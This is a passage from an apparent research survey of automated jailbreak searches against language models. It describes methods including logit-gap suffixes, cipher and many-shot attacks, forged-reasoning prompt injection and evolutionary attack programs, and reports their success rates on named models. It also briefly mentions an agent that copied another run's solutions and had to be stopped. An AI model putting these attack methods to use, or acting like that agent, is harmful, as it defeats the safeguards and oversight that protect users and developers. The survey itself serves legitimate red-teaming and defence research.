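*Logit-Gap Steering* (Li and Liu, 2025) provides direct evidence for this with a simpler measure. For the first token of the reply, it takes the model's highest score, or logit, for a token that begins a refusal and subtracts its highest logit for one that begins an agreement. The difference between two logits is the log of the ratio between the tokens' probabilities, so the change in this gap between a base model and its trained version is roughly ReGap for a one-token reply. In each of three small models, training increased the gap on at least 97.5% of 520 plain harmful requests.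 In one Llama model, the median gap rose from 0.8 to 12.7.

Li and Liu attack a model by searching for a suffix that reduces the difference to zero. They first restrict the search to a few dozen plausible tokens, then rank these by a score that estimates how much each would help. The highest-ranked token reduced the difference by 2.1 to 4.8 points, depending on the model. A random choice from the same tokens reduced it by 1.0 on Llama and increased it on the other two models, so the improvement came from the score.

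The full method uses eight suffixes, each followed by an agreeable opening. At least one of the eight worked on 38% to 95% of requests, depending on which of 13 open models was the target. The average was 76.9%, compared with 64.7% for eight GCG suffixes and 54.4% for eight random ones, all with a similar opening. Part of the success comes from the opening that Li and Liu add to their suffixes, which by itself succeeded on 58.5% of requests to the smallest Qwen2.5 model. On the largest, the opening alone succeeded on only 3.7%, compared with 37.9% for the full method. Success rates were higher where the final difference was smaller. Since the method was designed to reduce the difference, this is partly a check that it worked as intended, but the same pattern held for random suffixes.

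The first few tokens may also be informative for other attacks. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) compared scores for refusing and complying in 720 cases, and found that the scores clearly separated successful jailbreaks from failed ones within five tokens. The scores also matched the models' internal refusal directions in 10 of 12 combinations of model and attack. Both exceptions were on Qwen, so a list of typical refusal words may not suit every model.

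A defender can use the same kind of score to check whether a fix worked. Li and Liu trained two Qwen models to resist four of their suffixes, then searched again. The new search succeeded on 56.2% of requests to the smaller model but none of the requests to the larger one, which had apparently learned to resist more than those four suffixes.

Companies rarely provide the scores that these searches need. When Li and Liu limited their method to the 20 most probable tokens, as some commercial interfaces do, its first choice matched the unrestricted one at most 18% of the time. Suffixes from open models succeeded on 5.4% of requests to Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with 4.0% for an agreeable opening alone, a difference that could easily be chance. When a search has access only to the text of replies, a refusal doesn't show how close the model was to complying, unless the search samples the same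 prompt many times or finds some other sign of progress in the wording.

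## Searching over prompts, strategies and programs

A score can rank only the candidates that a search produces, so what the search varies matters too. GCG and ReMiss vary tokens, while PAIR and TAP vary whole messages. AutoDAN-Turbo and AutoRedTeamer vary written descriptions of attack strategies, and EvoSynth and AutoRISE vary the code that builds the attacks. Several newer papers argue that a larger search space contains attacks that narrower searches can't express. Their experiments mostly support the weaker claim that letting a search write code makes some attacks easier to find and use.

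### What a search can vary

| The search varies | Systems | What this adds |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | GCG, ReMiss | Strings that a person would be unlikely to write |
| Whole prompts | PAIR, TAP | Stories and arguments fitted to the request |
| Written strategies | AutoDAN-Turbo, AutoRedTeamer | Ideas that carry over from one request to the next |
| Attack programs | EvoSynth, AutoRISE | Exact computation, a different attack for each target, and messages that depend on earlier replies |

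PAIR's attacker model can already write any single message, so searching over strategies only changes which messages it is likely to write. Searching over programs also adds attacks that run over several turns.

Some methods deliberately shrink the search space. *Reasoning as an Attack Surface* (2026) describes each suffix with a short list of settings, and a genetic algorithm changes the settings instead of the tokens. If there were six settings with ten options each, the search would have only $10^6$ candidates. The smaller space is easier to search, but it excludes any suffix the settings can't describe.

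Other systems search at more than one of these levels. *REPRO* (2026) evolves whole prompts by combining several earlier ones, and also learns which strategies to favour. In *Evolving Jailbreaks* (2026), a candidate consists of a cipher idea described in ordinary language, code that encodes and decodes text, and a template from a fixed pool, so the search can find new ciphers but not new templates.

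### Strategies written in words

*STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues for searching over strategies because searching directly over text tends to produce similar prompts. A strategy might be "present the recipe as a lesson in a cookery course". An attacker model can apply that strategy to plum jam, honey or anything else, whereas a finished prompt about plum jam is hard to reuse.

AutoDAN-Turbo starts without a list of strategies. An attacker model writes a prompt, a scorer model rates the reply, and a summariser model describes the strategies that seem to help. The program stores these descriptions in a library and retrieves relevant ones for later attempts. When *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025) ran the published code, the discovery of new strategies began to level off within 300 rounds. The search was running out of attacks that the attacker model was likely to write, although the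 model could still have written any text.

AutoRedTeamer adds strategies from published research to its library, so other people have to discover those attacks first. *Paper2Skill* (2026) automates a similar step by turning each paper into a structured record of an attack's preconditions, steps and the parts an attacker can vary.

Systems that build a library of strategies can do worse than systems that only rewrite prompts. *Evolve the Method, Not the Prompts* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested both kinds on seven models. PAIR, which rewrites prompts, had an average success rate of 65.0%, compared with 51.4% for AutoRedTeamer and 49.7% for AutoDAN-Turbo, which use strategy libraries. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rates were 10.0% for PAIR, 10.5% for AutoRedTeamer and zero for AutoDAN-Turbo. The study used all three as baselines for its own method, and their developers might have configured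 them better.

### Does a list of strategies set a ceiling?

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Ceiling*, claim that a jailbreak method's effectiveness is "inherently bounded by the underlying strategy space". The largest earlier list they found had 40 strategies. They replaced fixed strategies with combinations of 18 elements in four groups: who makes the argument (4 options), what supports it (6), the situation (3) and the style of delivery (5). A strategy can leave out any group but not all four, so the number of strategies is

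$$(4+1)(6+1)(3+1)(5+1) - 1 = 839.$$

A genetic algorithm searches this space. It starts with 15 strategies, and GPT-3.5 writes a prompt from each. GPT-4o rates the target's replies from 1 to 4. High-scoring strategies exchange elements, and random mutations replace some elements with others from the same group. The search stops after a success or five generations, so it tries at most 75 strategies per request.

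On 50 harmful requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, this search succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 2% for PAIR and 4% for TAP. GPTFuzzer, which mutates human-written templates, also scored 4%. However, Huang and colleagues counted any reply rated 3 or higher as a success. A rating of 3 requires only "tangentially relevant information with dual-use potential", so the rate of complete answers may have been much lower.

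A search that can only choose from a list is bounded by that list. *Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026), which introduces such a search, acknowledges that the search's preset strategies may prevent it from discovering others. But PAIR has no such list, and its attacker model could write every prompt that the 839 strategies produce, so PAIR's 2% success rate on Claude must have come from which prompts the model tended to write.

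The size of the list also explains less of the result than the headline comparison suggests. Huang and colleagues tested their method with strategy spaces of several sizes. Even the weakest version beat the other methods by 74 percentage points, with a success rate of about 78%, and expanding the space added about 18 points. Most of the lead must come from other features of the method, such as the choice of elements, the instructions to GPT-3.5 or the scoring. GPTFuzzer did slightly better than the full method on Llama 3, with 96% against 92%.

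The search procedure can matter as much as the space it searches. *ECHO* (2026) compared four procedures on Llama 2 with the same operators, score and number of queries. The success rate was 5% for simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse candidate to keep exploring; 21% for a search that always built on the single best prompt; and 48% for one that kept ten promising prompts at each step. The full method, which also learned which operators to favour and stored good prompts, reached 59%. A comparison between spaces can therefore be misleading if the search procedures also differ.

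### What code adds

A program can carry out computations that language models often get wrong. For example, an attacker model may make mistakes when enciphering a long request, while a few lines of code apply the cipher correctly every time.

Code can also choose a different attack for each target, which is called routing. Suppose one attack works on 60% of requests to model A but never on model B, and another does the reverse. A search that picks between them at random succeeds 30% of the time. Routing each attack to the model it works on raises that to 60% without any new prompts.

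Branching on replies does add new attacks, namely the policies described earlier, which neither a single prompt nor an h4rm3l program can express.

EvoSynth, the system that Chen, Wang and colleagues built, uses all of these abilities. It assigns the work to several AI agents:

1. A reconnaissance agent studies earlier attempts and proposes a type of attack and a specific idea.
2. A second agent writes a Python program that carries out the idea. The program can call language models, and the agent revises the code when the judge gives it a low score.
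3. An exploitation agent chooses a program and uses it in a conversation of up to five turns.
4. If the attack fails, a coordinator decides whether to change the idea or the code.

With at most 180 queries to the target per request, EvoSynth's success rate averaged 95.9% across the seven models and was 85.5% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The next-best system, X-Teaming, plans conversations in words instead of writing code. Its success rate averaged 85.7% across the seven models and was 52.5% on Claude. The two systems' success rates were within two percentage points on three of the models, so code was not necessary for a high success rate on those three.

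When a simpler alternative replaced the agent that writes the programs, EvoSynth's average fell to 68.1%, a larger drop than for any other component. This is good evidence that the agent matters, but because it both writes the code and revises it after failures, the experiment doesn't separate the value of code from the value of repeated revision.

Chen, Wang and colleagues also compared 775 of the programs to see which features correlated with success. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, programs that made more calls to language models tended to do better, with a correlation of 0.20, but that explains only about 4% of the variation. On five of the seven models, the correlation was not statistically significant at the 5% level. Longer programs did no better on Claude. More elaborate code therefore only weakly predicted success, even though the system as a whole did well.

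### AutoRISE and its three sets of allowed edits

*AutoRISE* tests more directly whether a larger space helps, because it varies the edits that one agent may make. The agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, edits a Python file that controls the whole attack. The file contains a set of techniques, code that chooses which to use, and instructions for a generator model that writes the prompts.

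In each cycle, the agent reads the previous results, forms a hypothesis about what went wrong and edits the file. A separate program that the agent can't change then runs the attack for up to five minutes. Three judge models from different companies vote on every reply, and the agent keeps the edit only if the score improves. The score is

$$S = 0.6\,r + 0.1\,(d + n + c + t),$$

where $r$ is the success rate. The other terms measure how much the prompts differ from one another ($d$), how much they differ from recent cycles ($n$), and how many categories of harm ($c$) and target models ($t$) the attack covers.

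In the experiment, three versions of the agent each ran for 30 cycles against GPT-4.1, all starting from the same nine techniques. One version could change only numbers, such as how often to use each technique. Another could also rewrite the instructions for the generator model and add new techniques as written templates. The third could make any change to the file, including adding new code. The last column of the table, calculated from the published averages, is the part of the average late-phase score that does not come from the success rate.

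| Allowed edits | Success in first cycle | Average success, cycles 18–30 | Peak success | Score from other measures (maximum 0.40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| Numbers and templates | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Anything in the file | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

*AutoRISE* concludes that each larger set of edits "unlocks qualitatively new attacks". The version that could edit only numbers clearly reached a limit. It had found the best mix of the original techniques by cycle 17, and its agent did not change the settings after that. Adding templates raised both the average and the peak well above that limit.

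The case for code is weaker, because the peaks of the template and free-edit versions differ by two points, or about one success in a cycle of 50 prompts. Both versions found ways to jailbreak GPT-4.1 more than 80% of the time. The main difference is that the free-edit version stayed near its peak, while the template version reached 83% in one cycle but ended at 60%.

A 15-point difference in the averages is too large to come from chance variation in individual prompts, but each version ran only once. All three versions began with an identical program and still scored between 17% and 30% in the first column, which shows how noisy one cycle can be. An agent that finds a good idea early by chance could also keep its lead for the rest of the run.

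The free-edit agent also had a head start. In its second cycle, it used knowledge from earlier AutoRISE runs to add five ways of building prompts in code, along with advice on attacking GPT-4.1, and its success rate rose from 21% to 50%. The template agent did not write such advice until its seventh cycle, which brought the largest improvement of the run. The rules allowed this advice in both versions, so this part of the free-edit agent's lead did not depend on writing code.

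The free-edit agent also improved its success rate by making fewer attempts. According to its notes, the first 24 prompts in a cycle succeeded over 90% of the time and later ones about half the time. At those rates, a cycle of 36 prompts would have a 77% success rate, compared with 69% for a cycle of 50, although the longer cycle would produce more jailbreaks. In cycle 18, the agent shortened its cycles from 300 seconds to 180. The late-phase average starts with that cycle, so some of the difference probably comes from stopping earlier.

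### Whether the new code found new attacks

The free-edit agent wrote eight functions that build prompts in code, which *AutoRISE* describes as forms that the narrower versions could not express. Most of them present the request as part of an official document, such as a peer review, sworn testimony or a training manual. But the template agent added similar techniques, based on a reply to peer reviewers, a legal deposition and a technical audit. The peer-review template succeeded every time in its first cycle. Both agents found much the same class of attack, though the free-edit agent wrote code and the template agent gave instructions to a language model.

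Code did make the attacks easier to vary. Several functions combine one of three openings with one of three main texts, and another function joins the opening from one function to the body from a different one. With $N$ functions to draw from, there are $N(N-1)$ ordered pairs, so eight functions would give 56. Most of these pairs are variations on the same idea. They may help a search avoid repetition, but a developer would learn little from them about which kinds of attack work.

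The extra variety doesn't show up in the scores either. The measures other than success added 0.25 to the free-edit version's score, about the same as for the template version and less than for the numbers-only version. Novelty never rose above 0.375 in the free-edit run, but reached 0.675 in the eleventh cycle of the template run. These measures mostly compare the wording of prompts, so they can't identify a new attack class, but they don't suggest that the largest space produced the most varied attacks.

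The comparison may underestimate what programs can do against a mix of target models or over a long conversation. GPT-4.1 was the only target, so the agent couldn't gain anything from routing by model, although it did route by category of harm. None of the eight functions adapts to the target's replies.

### AutoRISE against stronger models

A longer run of 150 cycles attacked GPT-5.4 and OpenAI's o4-mini, with the agent free to edit anything in the file. The original techniques stalled at success rates of 1% to 2%. Two techniques that *AutoRISE* calls "structural inventions" eventually produced 97% of the successful attacks:

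- For GPT-5.4, a program generated a random substitution cipher, taught it to the model with harmless examples, and then sent the request in the cipher.
- For o4-mini, a program placed a series of harmless questions and answers before the harmful request, so that answering appeared to continue the pattern.

The agent could have written either program in the first cycle, but the cipher did not appear until cycle 101, and it then needed several repairs. At different points GPT-5.4 decoded the request but gave a harmless answer, replied in a cipher that the judges couldn't read, or repeated the decoded request without answering it. A small change in cycle 113 raised the success rate on GPT-5.4 to between 33% and 60% over the next few cycles. The technique for o4-mini appeared even later and reached a success rate of 50% to 60%. A 30-cycle run like the ones against GPT-4.1 would have ended long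 before either discovery.

Routing mattered here because each technique failed on the other model. After the agent varied the prompts to make them less repetitive, the combined success rate fell from its earlier high and settled between 10% and 17%. Over the whole run, 258 of 5,097 attempts succeeded.

*AutoRISE* also took 200 prompts that had succeeded against the two stronger models and tried them on others. They succeeded in 44.5% of attempts on Grok 4 and about 41% on Kimi K2.5 and Phi-4-mini, but only 8.5% on GPT-5.2. An equivalent set from a run against four weaker models succeeded in 21% of attempts on Grok 4 and 23% on Kimi K2.5.

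Both inventions resemble methods that researchers published in 2024. Bijection learning teaches a model a random cipher through examples, and many-shot jailbreaking fills the prompt with examples before the real request. The published many-shot attack used examples of a model answering harmful requests, whereas the AutoRISE agent used harmless ones. The collection in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* shows that human attackers were also familiar with ciphers.

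The agent's instructions, reproduced in the appendix to *AutoRISE*, do not name either invention. They do suggest "encoding tricks" such as standard ciphers and reversed text. The nine starting techniques also included encodings, as well as prompts with a few examples of harmful answers, so the agent began with simpler techniques related to both inventions. The agent was told to invent techniques, and its instructions mention "novel approaches listed below", but only general advice follows. An earlier version may have contained a list, or the phrase may be a drafting error.

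The agent could also have known the 2024 methods from its training. Claude Opus 4.6 is a 2026 model, and according to its log, the agent tried several ideas from recent research before it turned to ciphers. *AutoRISE* did not test whether the agent could describe the two methods before the run began.

A search space much smaller than the space of all programs could express both inventions, with one attack assigned to each target. The cipher attack combines a fixed rule with an explanation and some harmless examples, which is almost exactly how the library in *Plentiful Jailbreaks with String Compositions* builds its prompts. The attack on o4-mini is a template. The agent contributed by choosing these attacks, debugging them and working out which model each one suited.

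*AutoRISE* did not repeat its three-way comparison on the stronger models, which it lists as a limitation. An agent limited to templates might have found the attack on o4-mini, but it would probably have struggled with the cipher, since a generator model would have had to encode every request without mistakes. Running the template-only agent for 150 cycles against the same two models would show how much of the result depended on code and how much on the length of the search.

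## Whether searches find new attack classes or recombine known ones

Both of AutoRISE's inventions resembled attacks published two years earlier. If other searches also mostly recombine known mechanisms, developers can use them to test how a model handles combinations of familiar attacks, but will get little warning of unfamiliar ones.

### Three kinds of novelty

An attack can be new in three ways. It can have new wording, as when an attacker model writes another bedtime story about a jam-maker. It can combine known mechanisms for the first time, such as a bedtime story with part of the recipe in cipher. Or it can work for a reason that no earlier attack relied on, which makes it the first of a new attack class.

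Searches often produce new wording, but whether they also find new mechanisms depends partly on how finely mechanisms are classified. Damianakis and Psounis mapped 35 techniques from an earlier study of human testers onto their own classification of prompt injections. Two standard encodings, Base64 and ROT13, are separate techniques on the earlier list but belong to one category in the classification. If a search started with only ROT13 and produced Base64, it would have found a new technique according to the list but not according to the classification. In other cases the classification is finer than the list. For example, the list's single entry for requests written in the database language SQL covers two mechanisms in the classification.

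The same problem affects one of the best candidates for a new mechanism. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes an attacker model that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning, mainly on prompt injection. Early in training, the model told its targets to ignore their previous instructions. Later it learned to plant text imitating the target's reasoning in a search result, so that the target acts on the planted plan as if it were its own. Wallace and colleagues call this attack "independently novel", although another group found it at about the same time.

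Whether the attack was new depends on how broadly its mechanism is defined. Forging the model's own reasoning was new, but it belongs to an old class of attacks that forge text from a source the model trusts. GPT-Red also used this broader method when it posed as a trusted administrator and got an AI-run vending business to cut its prices.

A developer could choose between the two descriptions by testing defences. If training a model to distrust forged administrator messages also protected it against forged reasoning, that would be a good reason to put the attacks in one class. If it didn't, the developer would have to treat forged reasoning as a separate problem.

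### The Adversarial Déjà Vu hypothesis

Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, a paper published at ICLR 2026, propose that most new jailbreaks recombine a limited stock of old tactics. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A jailbreak is made of skills, which are small tactics that one can name and describe, such as presenting a request as academic research.
2. Different attacks share many skills. Dabas and colleagues extracted 16,901 skills from 32 attack papers and compressed them into a dictionary of about 397 basic ones, called primitives.
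3. Primitives from attacks published before 15 August 2024 can account for the skills in later attacks, with an average of five to seven primitives per skill.
4. As the dictionary takes in more attacks, its ability to explain unseen ones rises and then levels off.
5. So new jailbreaks contain few new skills, and most of them are recombinations.

Dictionary learning, in its standard form, represents each skill as a vector. To explain a new skill $s$ with primitives $d_1, \dots, d_K$, the method looks for weights $w_k$ that minimise

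$$\Big\| s - \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k d_k \Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{K} |w_k|.$$

The first term penalises a poor match. The second pushes most weights to zero, so that only a few primitives remain.

One objection is that a dictionary can be too flexible. A primitive as vague as "give the model a reason to comply" would explain almost any jailbreak, including ones not yet invented. Very small primitives cause a similar problem, since they could be combined to produce an original attack, just as letters can spell out an original book. Limiting each explanation to a few primitives helps less than one might expect, because there are about $5 \times 10^{12}$ ways to choose six primitives from 397, even before setting their weights.

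Dabas and colleagues have some evidence against this objection. They fixed the dictionary before testing it on later attacks, so they could not have fitted it to those attacks. They also trained two small open models to resist combinations of primitives. The models gave fewer harmful replies to unseen attacks without refusing many more harmless requests, and covering more primitives in training made them more robust. Empty labels would be unlikely to help in this way. However, training on any equally varied set of attacks might also help, so the result is better evidence that the primitives are useful than that they are complete.

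The cutoff date is the better argument, but the papers run only to November 2024, so they include only about three months of later attacks. If a new mechanism appears once every year or two, a window that short would probably miss it. A stricter check would be to remove every cipher attack from the earlier papers, rebuild the dictionary and test how well its primitives explain ciphers. If they still appeared to explain them well, the primitives would be too vague to show that any attack is a recombination.

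The hypothesis is mostly about attacks that human researchers designed. If it is right, a search that only recombines known skills could still find most of the attacks that people will publish next.

### Claudini: better algorithms from published parts

*Claudini* shows that recombining known attack methods can produce stronger ones. An AI agent, Claude Opus 4.6 in the main experiments, received the code and results of 33 published methods and repeatedly wrote and tested new ones. One experiment targeted GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. An attack succeeded if the model classified a harmful request as safe. The agent developed its algorithms on a single request. On 40 other requests, the best algorithms from two separate runs succeeded 75% and 80% of the time, compared with 47.5% for the best published method.

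These are new algorithms, but they don't produce a new class of attack. Like GCG, each one searches for tokens that force a chosen output. An agent could invent an original optimiser in this setting and still produce only more suffixes of the same kind.

Even among the algorithms, the researchers found that new ideas were rare. Most versions changed only the settings of an earlier one, and most of the real progress came from combining parts of published methods. The best algorithm from one run merged two existing optimisers. The best from the other added iterated local search to a published method, so that the program changes a few tokens when it gets stuck and then resumes. The researchers say that most of the new ideas were ways to keep the search from staying stuck. But iterated local search is a standard technique, for which they cite a 2003 handbook chapter, so the agent's contribution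 was to apply it to this problem.

To see how much the agents depended on the library, the researchers started two of them with only GCG. The task was to make Qwen2.5-7B produce random sequences of tokens, and a lower loss is better.

| Agent | Best loss with all 33 methods | Best loss with only GCG |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.12 | 2.12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.06 | 6.03 |

The strongest published method scored 3.78 with its default settings and 1.70 after automatic tuning. Without the library, Opus beat the untuned method but not the tuned one.

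The agents still had internet access, though, and Opus used it to find a published method called Probe Sampling. GPT-5.5 mostly adjusted GCG's settings. It also found a Claude run on the same machines and started copying that run's solutions, so the researchers stopped it and restarted from an earlier point. The experiment shows that a convenient library helps a great deal, but not what an agent would invent without access to earlier work, some of which was probably in both agents' training data.

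GPT-5.5 also found what looks more like a new mechanism, at least for this task. The input had room for the whole target sequence, so the agent put the sequence there instead of searching for a string that would force the model to produce it. This gave a loss of 0.04 on new sequences, lower than any of the agents' optimisers achieved. The researchers wanted to study new attack algorithms, so they excluded the trick from their main comparison and told the agent not to pursue it. When they tried it on prompt injection, it did worse than the best tuned published method. Excluding it was sensible, but it shows that the designers of a search may rule out an unexpected mechanism because it doesn't solve the problem they had in mind.

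### RedDarwin and its ten attacks without parents

In *RedDarwin*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to a much wider range of jailbreaks. They turned 47 published attacks, including PAIR, TAP, FlipAttack and h4rm3l, into programs that an AI agent could run and edit. The agent, running on Kimi K3, produced new attacks by revising one attack, combining two, or proposing one without an assigned parent attack. It tested each candidate on 50 harmful requests and four models, studied the failures and revised the code. The system then kept the candidate if it beat its parent or, if it had none, a related attack.

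When choosing attacks to combine, the program favours those whose earlier offspring did well, whatever their own success rate. If parent $i$ has $n$ offspring with average success rates $R_1, \dots, R_n$, the program draws a score

$$\theta_i \sim \text{Beta}\Big(1 + \sum_{j=1}^{n} R_j,\; 1 + \sum_{j=1}^{n} (1 - R_j)\Big)$$

and prefers parents with high scores. An untried parent has an expected score of 0.5, while one with two offspring at 90% and 70% has an expected score of 0.65. Because the scores are random draws, parents with little record still get chances.

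A weak attack can contribute to a strong one. One combination encoded requests as emoji puzzles and succeeded only 36.5% of the time, and the program did not keep it as an attack. The agent later reused the emoji encoding in another combination, which succeeded on every request and every model in development.

Revision improved 44 of the 47 original attacks and raised their average success rate from 18.8% to 47.3%. The table compares the three methods, with averages calculated from the published results. The last two columns cover only the attacks that did best in development, which Ma and colleagues selected for further testing. These tests used 50 new requests and seven models, three of which, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, were not used in development.

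| Method | Candidates | Average in development | Selected attacks, new requests | Selected attacks, Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revising one attack | 47 | 47.3% | 73.4% (five attacks) | 57.6% |
| Combining two attacks | 15 | 84.0% | 85.0% (three attacks) | 47.3% |
| No assigned parent | 10 | 83.2% | 72.2% (three attacks) | 23.3% |

Attacks without parents averaged a high 83.2%, but the agent had refined them on the same requests used to measure that average, and the combinations did just as well. On new requests, the selected attacks without parents did worse than the selected combinations, especially on Gemini. With only three attacks in each group, the difference could be partly luck. Still, there is no sign in these results that the attacks without parents exploit a deeper or more general weakness.

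Even when an attack had "no assigned parent", the agent could see the existing attacks and the record of earlier trials, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that it drew on them. Most of the ten attacks follow a common plan. A helper model turns the request into a partial version, such as an outline or a damaged text. The target then receives a task, such as editing or restoring this version, that requires it to supply the missing content.

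Several of the ten closely resemble earlier attacks. Two ask the target to reason backwards from an outcome to its causes. In describing an earlier combination, Ma and colleagues credit that idea to CognitiveOverload, one of the attacks it was built from. Others present the request as work on a scholarly or official document, as AutoRISE's agent had done.

Palimpsest is a better candidate for a new mechanism. It deletes part of the text so that the target has to guess what is missing, whereas a cipher preserves all the information. It succeeded on every request to three of the development models but on none to the fourth, GPT-5.6 Luna. But the library already contained Puzzler, which gets a model to infer a request from clues. Whether guessing missing words differs from guessing a hidden request again depends on how finely attacks are categorized.

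Ma and colleagues found 364 distinct fine-grained mechanisms in the 65 attacks that the program kept, and many of these mechanisms recur in several attacks. They conclude that strong attacks often come from new combinations of mechanisms rather than from a few that work well everywhere. To measure invention more directly, one could count how many of the 364 appear in none of the original 47 attacks, then test whether the new attacks still work without those mechanisms.

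Meaning displacement, which makes a harmless word stand for a forbidden one, is a useful test case because neither Doublespeak nor ICO is in the library. Going by Ma and colleagues' descriptions, none of the ten attacks without parents uses this technique.

One revision comes close, however. The library includes EmojiJailbreak, which replaces words with fixed emoji and succeeded 0.5% of the time. The agent's revised version builds a picture puzzle for each request, adds a legend that explains the symbols, and asks the target to decode the puzzle as part of a story. It succeeded 60.5% of the time. The legend gives a harmless symbol a forbidden meaning, much as the context does in Doublespeak, but it states the meaning outright instead of leaving the model to infer it.

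This attack counts as meaning displacement only under a broad definition. Even then, it isn't clear that the agent found the idea independently. The library contained emoji substitution and ciphers taught through examples, and Kimi K3 may have learned about Doublespeak in training.

### Strategy collapse

A search can also fail to find new classes because it keeps returning to what already works. Liu and colleagues call this strategy collapse. Suppose a role play works on 60% of attempts, and a rough first version of an unfamiliar idea works on 10%. A single attempt at the new idea will fail nine times out of ten. If the search then concentrates on the role play, it may never improve the new idea enough to show how well it could work.

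In preliminary experiments for GPT-Red, Wallace and colleagues found that an attacker trained against a single target model often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training against several targets with different strengths helped, because no single attack worked well on all of them. In an experiment with nine targets, attacks developed for one model often failed on the others, which suggests that the attacker had learned to adapt to each.

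*Active Attacks* (2025) instead changes the target, fine-tuning it after each round to resist the attacks that have just succeeded, so the attacker gains less by repeating them. Both methods push a search away from attacks it has already found, but neither directs it toward any particular kind of new attack.

Another remedy is to keep an archive of varied attacks. MAP-Elites, a method from evolutionary computing, divides possible solutions into cells by chosen features and keeps the best solution in each cell, so a weak attack survives if it is the best of its kind. Mitra (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety*, used six strategies, six encoding options and six ranges of prompt length, which gave $6 \times 6 \times 6 = 216$ cells. The search filled 36 of them and made little progress after about 20 of its 30 generations.

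This small study detected refusals by looking for stock phrases and used one generic request throughout, so it is weak evidence of how vulnerable particular models are. Even in a larger study, the archive would preserve only the kinds of variety that its designer chose to record. If someone added a form of meaning displacement to the search, the program might file it under "hypothetical" with no encoding, and would then discard it unless it scored higher than the best ordinary hypothetical story. The search also builds its prompts from templates for the same six strategies, so it could not have produced such an attack by itself.

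### STAR: looking for strategies in activation space

Liu and colleagues try to avoid preset categories by searching a model's internal activations, the numbers that it computes while processing text. Their system, STAR, generates strategies as follows:

1. A language model writes 100 jailbreak strategies, known as seeds, and 100 paraphrases of each.
2. For each seed, the program finds a steering vector, a list of numbers that makes the model likely to write that strategy when added to its activations.
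3. Principal component analysis finds the main directions in which the 100 vectors differ.
4. The program mixes these directions at random to make a new vector, adds it to the activations and asks the model for a strategy.

If $\mu$ is the average of the seed vectors, $c_i$ is one of the main directions and $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the seeds along it, a new vector is

$$v = \mu + \sum_i w_i c_i, \qquad w_i \sim N(0, \lambda_i).$$

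Another model, trained by reinforcement learning, then turns each strategy into a prompt. STAR generates strategies without regard to how well earlier ones worked, so earlier successes can't narrow this part of the search to the same few ideas.

Liu and colleagues measured variety as the average distance between strategies, using numerical representations of their text.

| Source of strategies | Average distance |
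|---|---|
| Asking the same model directly | 0.16 |
| The 100 seeds | 0.35 |
| STAR with 20 seeds | 0.18 |
| STAR with 50 seeds | 0.37 |
| STAR with 100 seeds | 0.50 |

With 100 seeds, STAR's strategies were more varied than the seeds. In a larger comparison of 500 strategies from each system, STAR had an average distance of 0.51, compared with 0.32 for AutoDAN-Turbo. But with only 20 seeds, STAR's strategies were little more varied than those produced by asking the model directly. Its success rate on Llama 2 stayed between 76% and 79% regardless of the number of seeds, so a tester who looked only at that rate wouldn't notice the loss of variety.

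The formula helps explain why the seeds matter so much. STAR recombines known strategies in a literal, mathematical sense, because every new vector is a mixture of the seed vectors. Twenty seeds differ from one another in at most 19 independent directions, while a model's activations typically have thousands of dimensions.

A mixture of vectors may not produce a strategy that reads like a mixture, though. Liu and colleagues report several strategies that were absent from the seeds, including "syntactic decomposition" and "paradoxical choice". These may already be known in the field, even if they are new to STAR. Syntactic decomposition, judging by its name, resembles payload splitting. The distances also compare only descriptions of strategies, and strategies with very different descriptions can exploit the same weakness in a model.

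Liu and colleagues used STAR's strategies as starting points for GPTFuzzer's mutations. GPTFuzzer's feedback raised the success rate but reduced the variety that STAR was designed to preserve.

### Withholding a known class

Researchers could test whether a search can discover a new attack class by hiding a known class from it and seeing whether it finds that class. *Unlearning as Ablation* (Yang, 2025) proposes a similar test for scientific discovery. Researchers would remove a theorem from a model, along with its paraphrases and any intermediate results that lead to it, and then ask the model to derive the theorem from what remained. Yang did not run the experiment, and nobody appears to have published a version for jailbreaks.

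Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2026), in *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors*, describe a search that starts from random tokens and uses no templates or attacker model, so it has no published attacks to copy. They sort the resulting suffixes into six familiar strategies, including role play and imitation code, and conclude that the search rediscovered them. But the suffixes are mostly garbled, and a fragment that mentions a character isn't necessarily role play. If role play makes an attack succeed, deleting that fragment should lower the attack's success rate more than deleting another fragment of the same length.

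A full test for meaning displacement could work like this:

1. Choose a target that is vulnerable to meaning displacement but resists most other attacks, so that the search can't succeed with an ordinary role play.
2. Remove the class from the search's library, instructions, starting examples and attacker model, and block internet access.
3. Question the attacker model about the class, directly and with hints, to check that the removal worked.
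4. Run the search many times, alongside an identical search that still has access to the class.
5. Check how each successful attack works, for instance by replacing the context with unrelated sentences. If the prompt relied on meaning displacement, the target should no longer understand the request.

The second step is the hardest. Yang notes that models can often recover supposedly forgotten material after a little extra training or the right prompt. It is also unclear how much to remove. A model could get the idea of meaning displacement from emoji with a legend, ciphers taught through examples, or spies' code words in novels. A model that didn't know people use code words would have a poor grasp of language, so its failure to find the attack would reveal little. Removing what the model knows about such jailbreaks, but leaving its ordinary knowledge of code words, would be more reasonable.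 The test would then show whether the search can turn a familiar idea into an attack.

An easier version would use an attacker model whose training data ends before anyone had published the class, which avoids having to make the model forget it. But an older model may be too weak to carry out the attack even if it comes up with the idea. The identical search in the fourth step would help show whether the model lacks the idea or the skill. If the model can use meaning displacement when the library includes it but never comes up with it otherwise, it probably lacks the idea.

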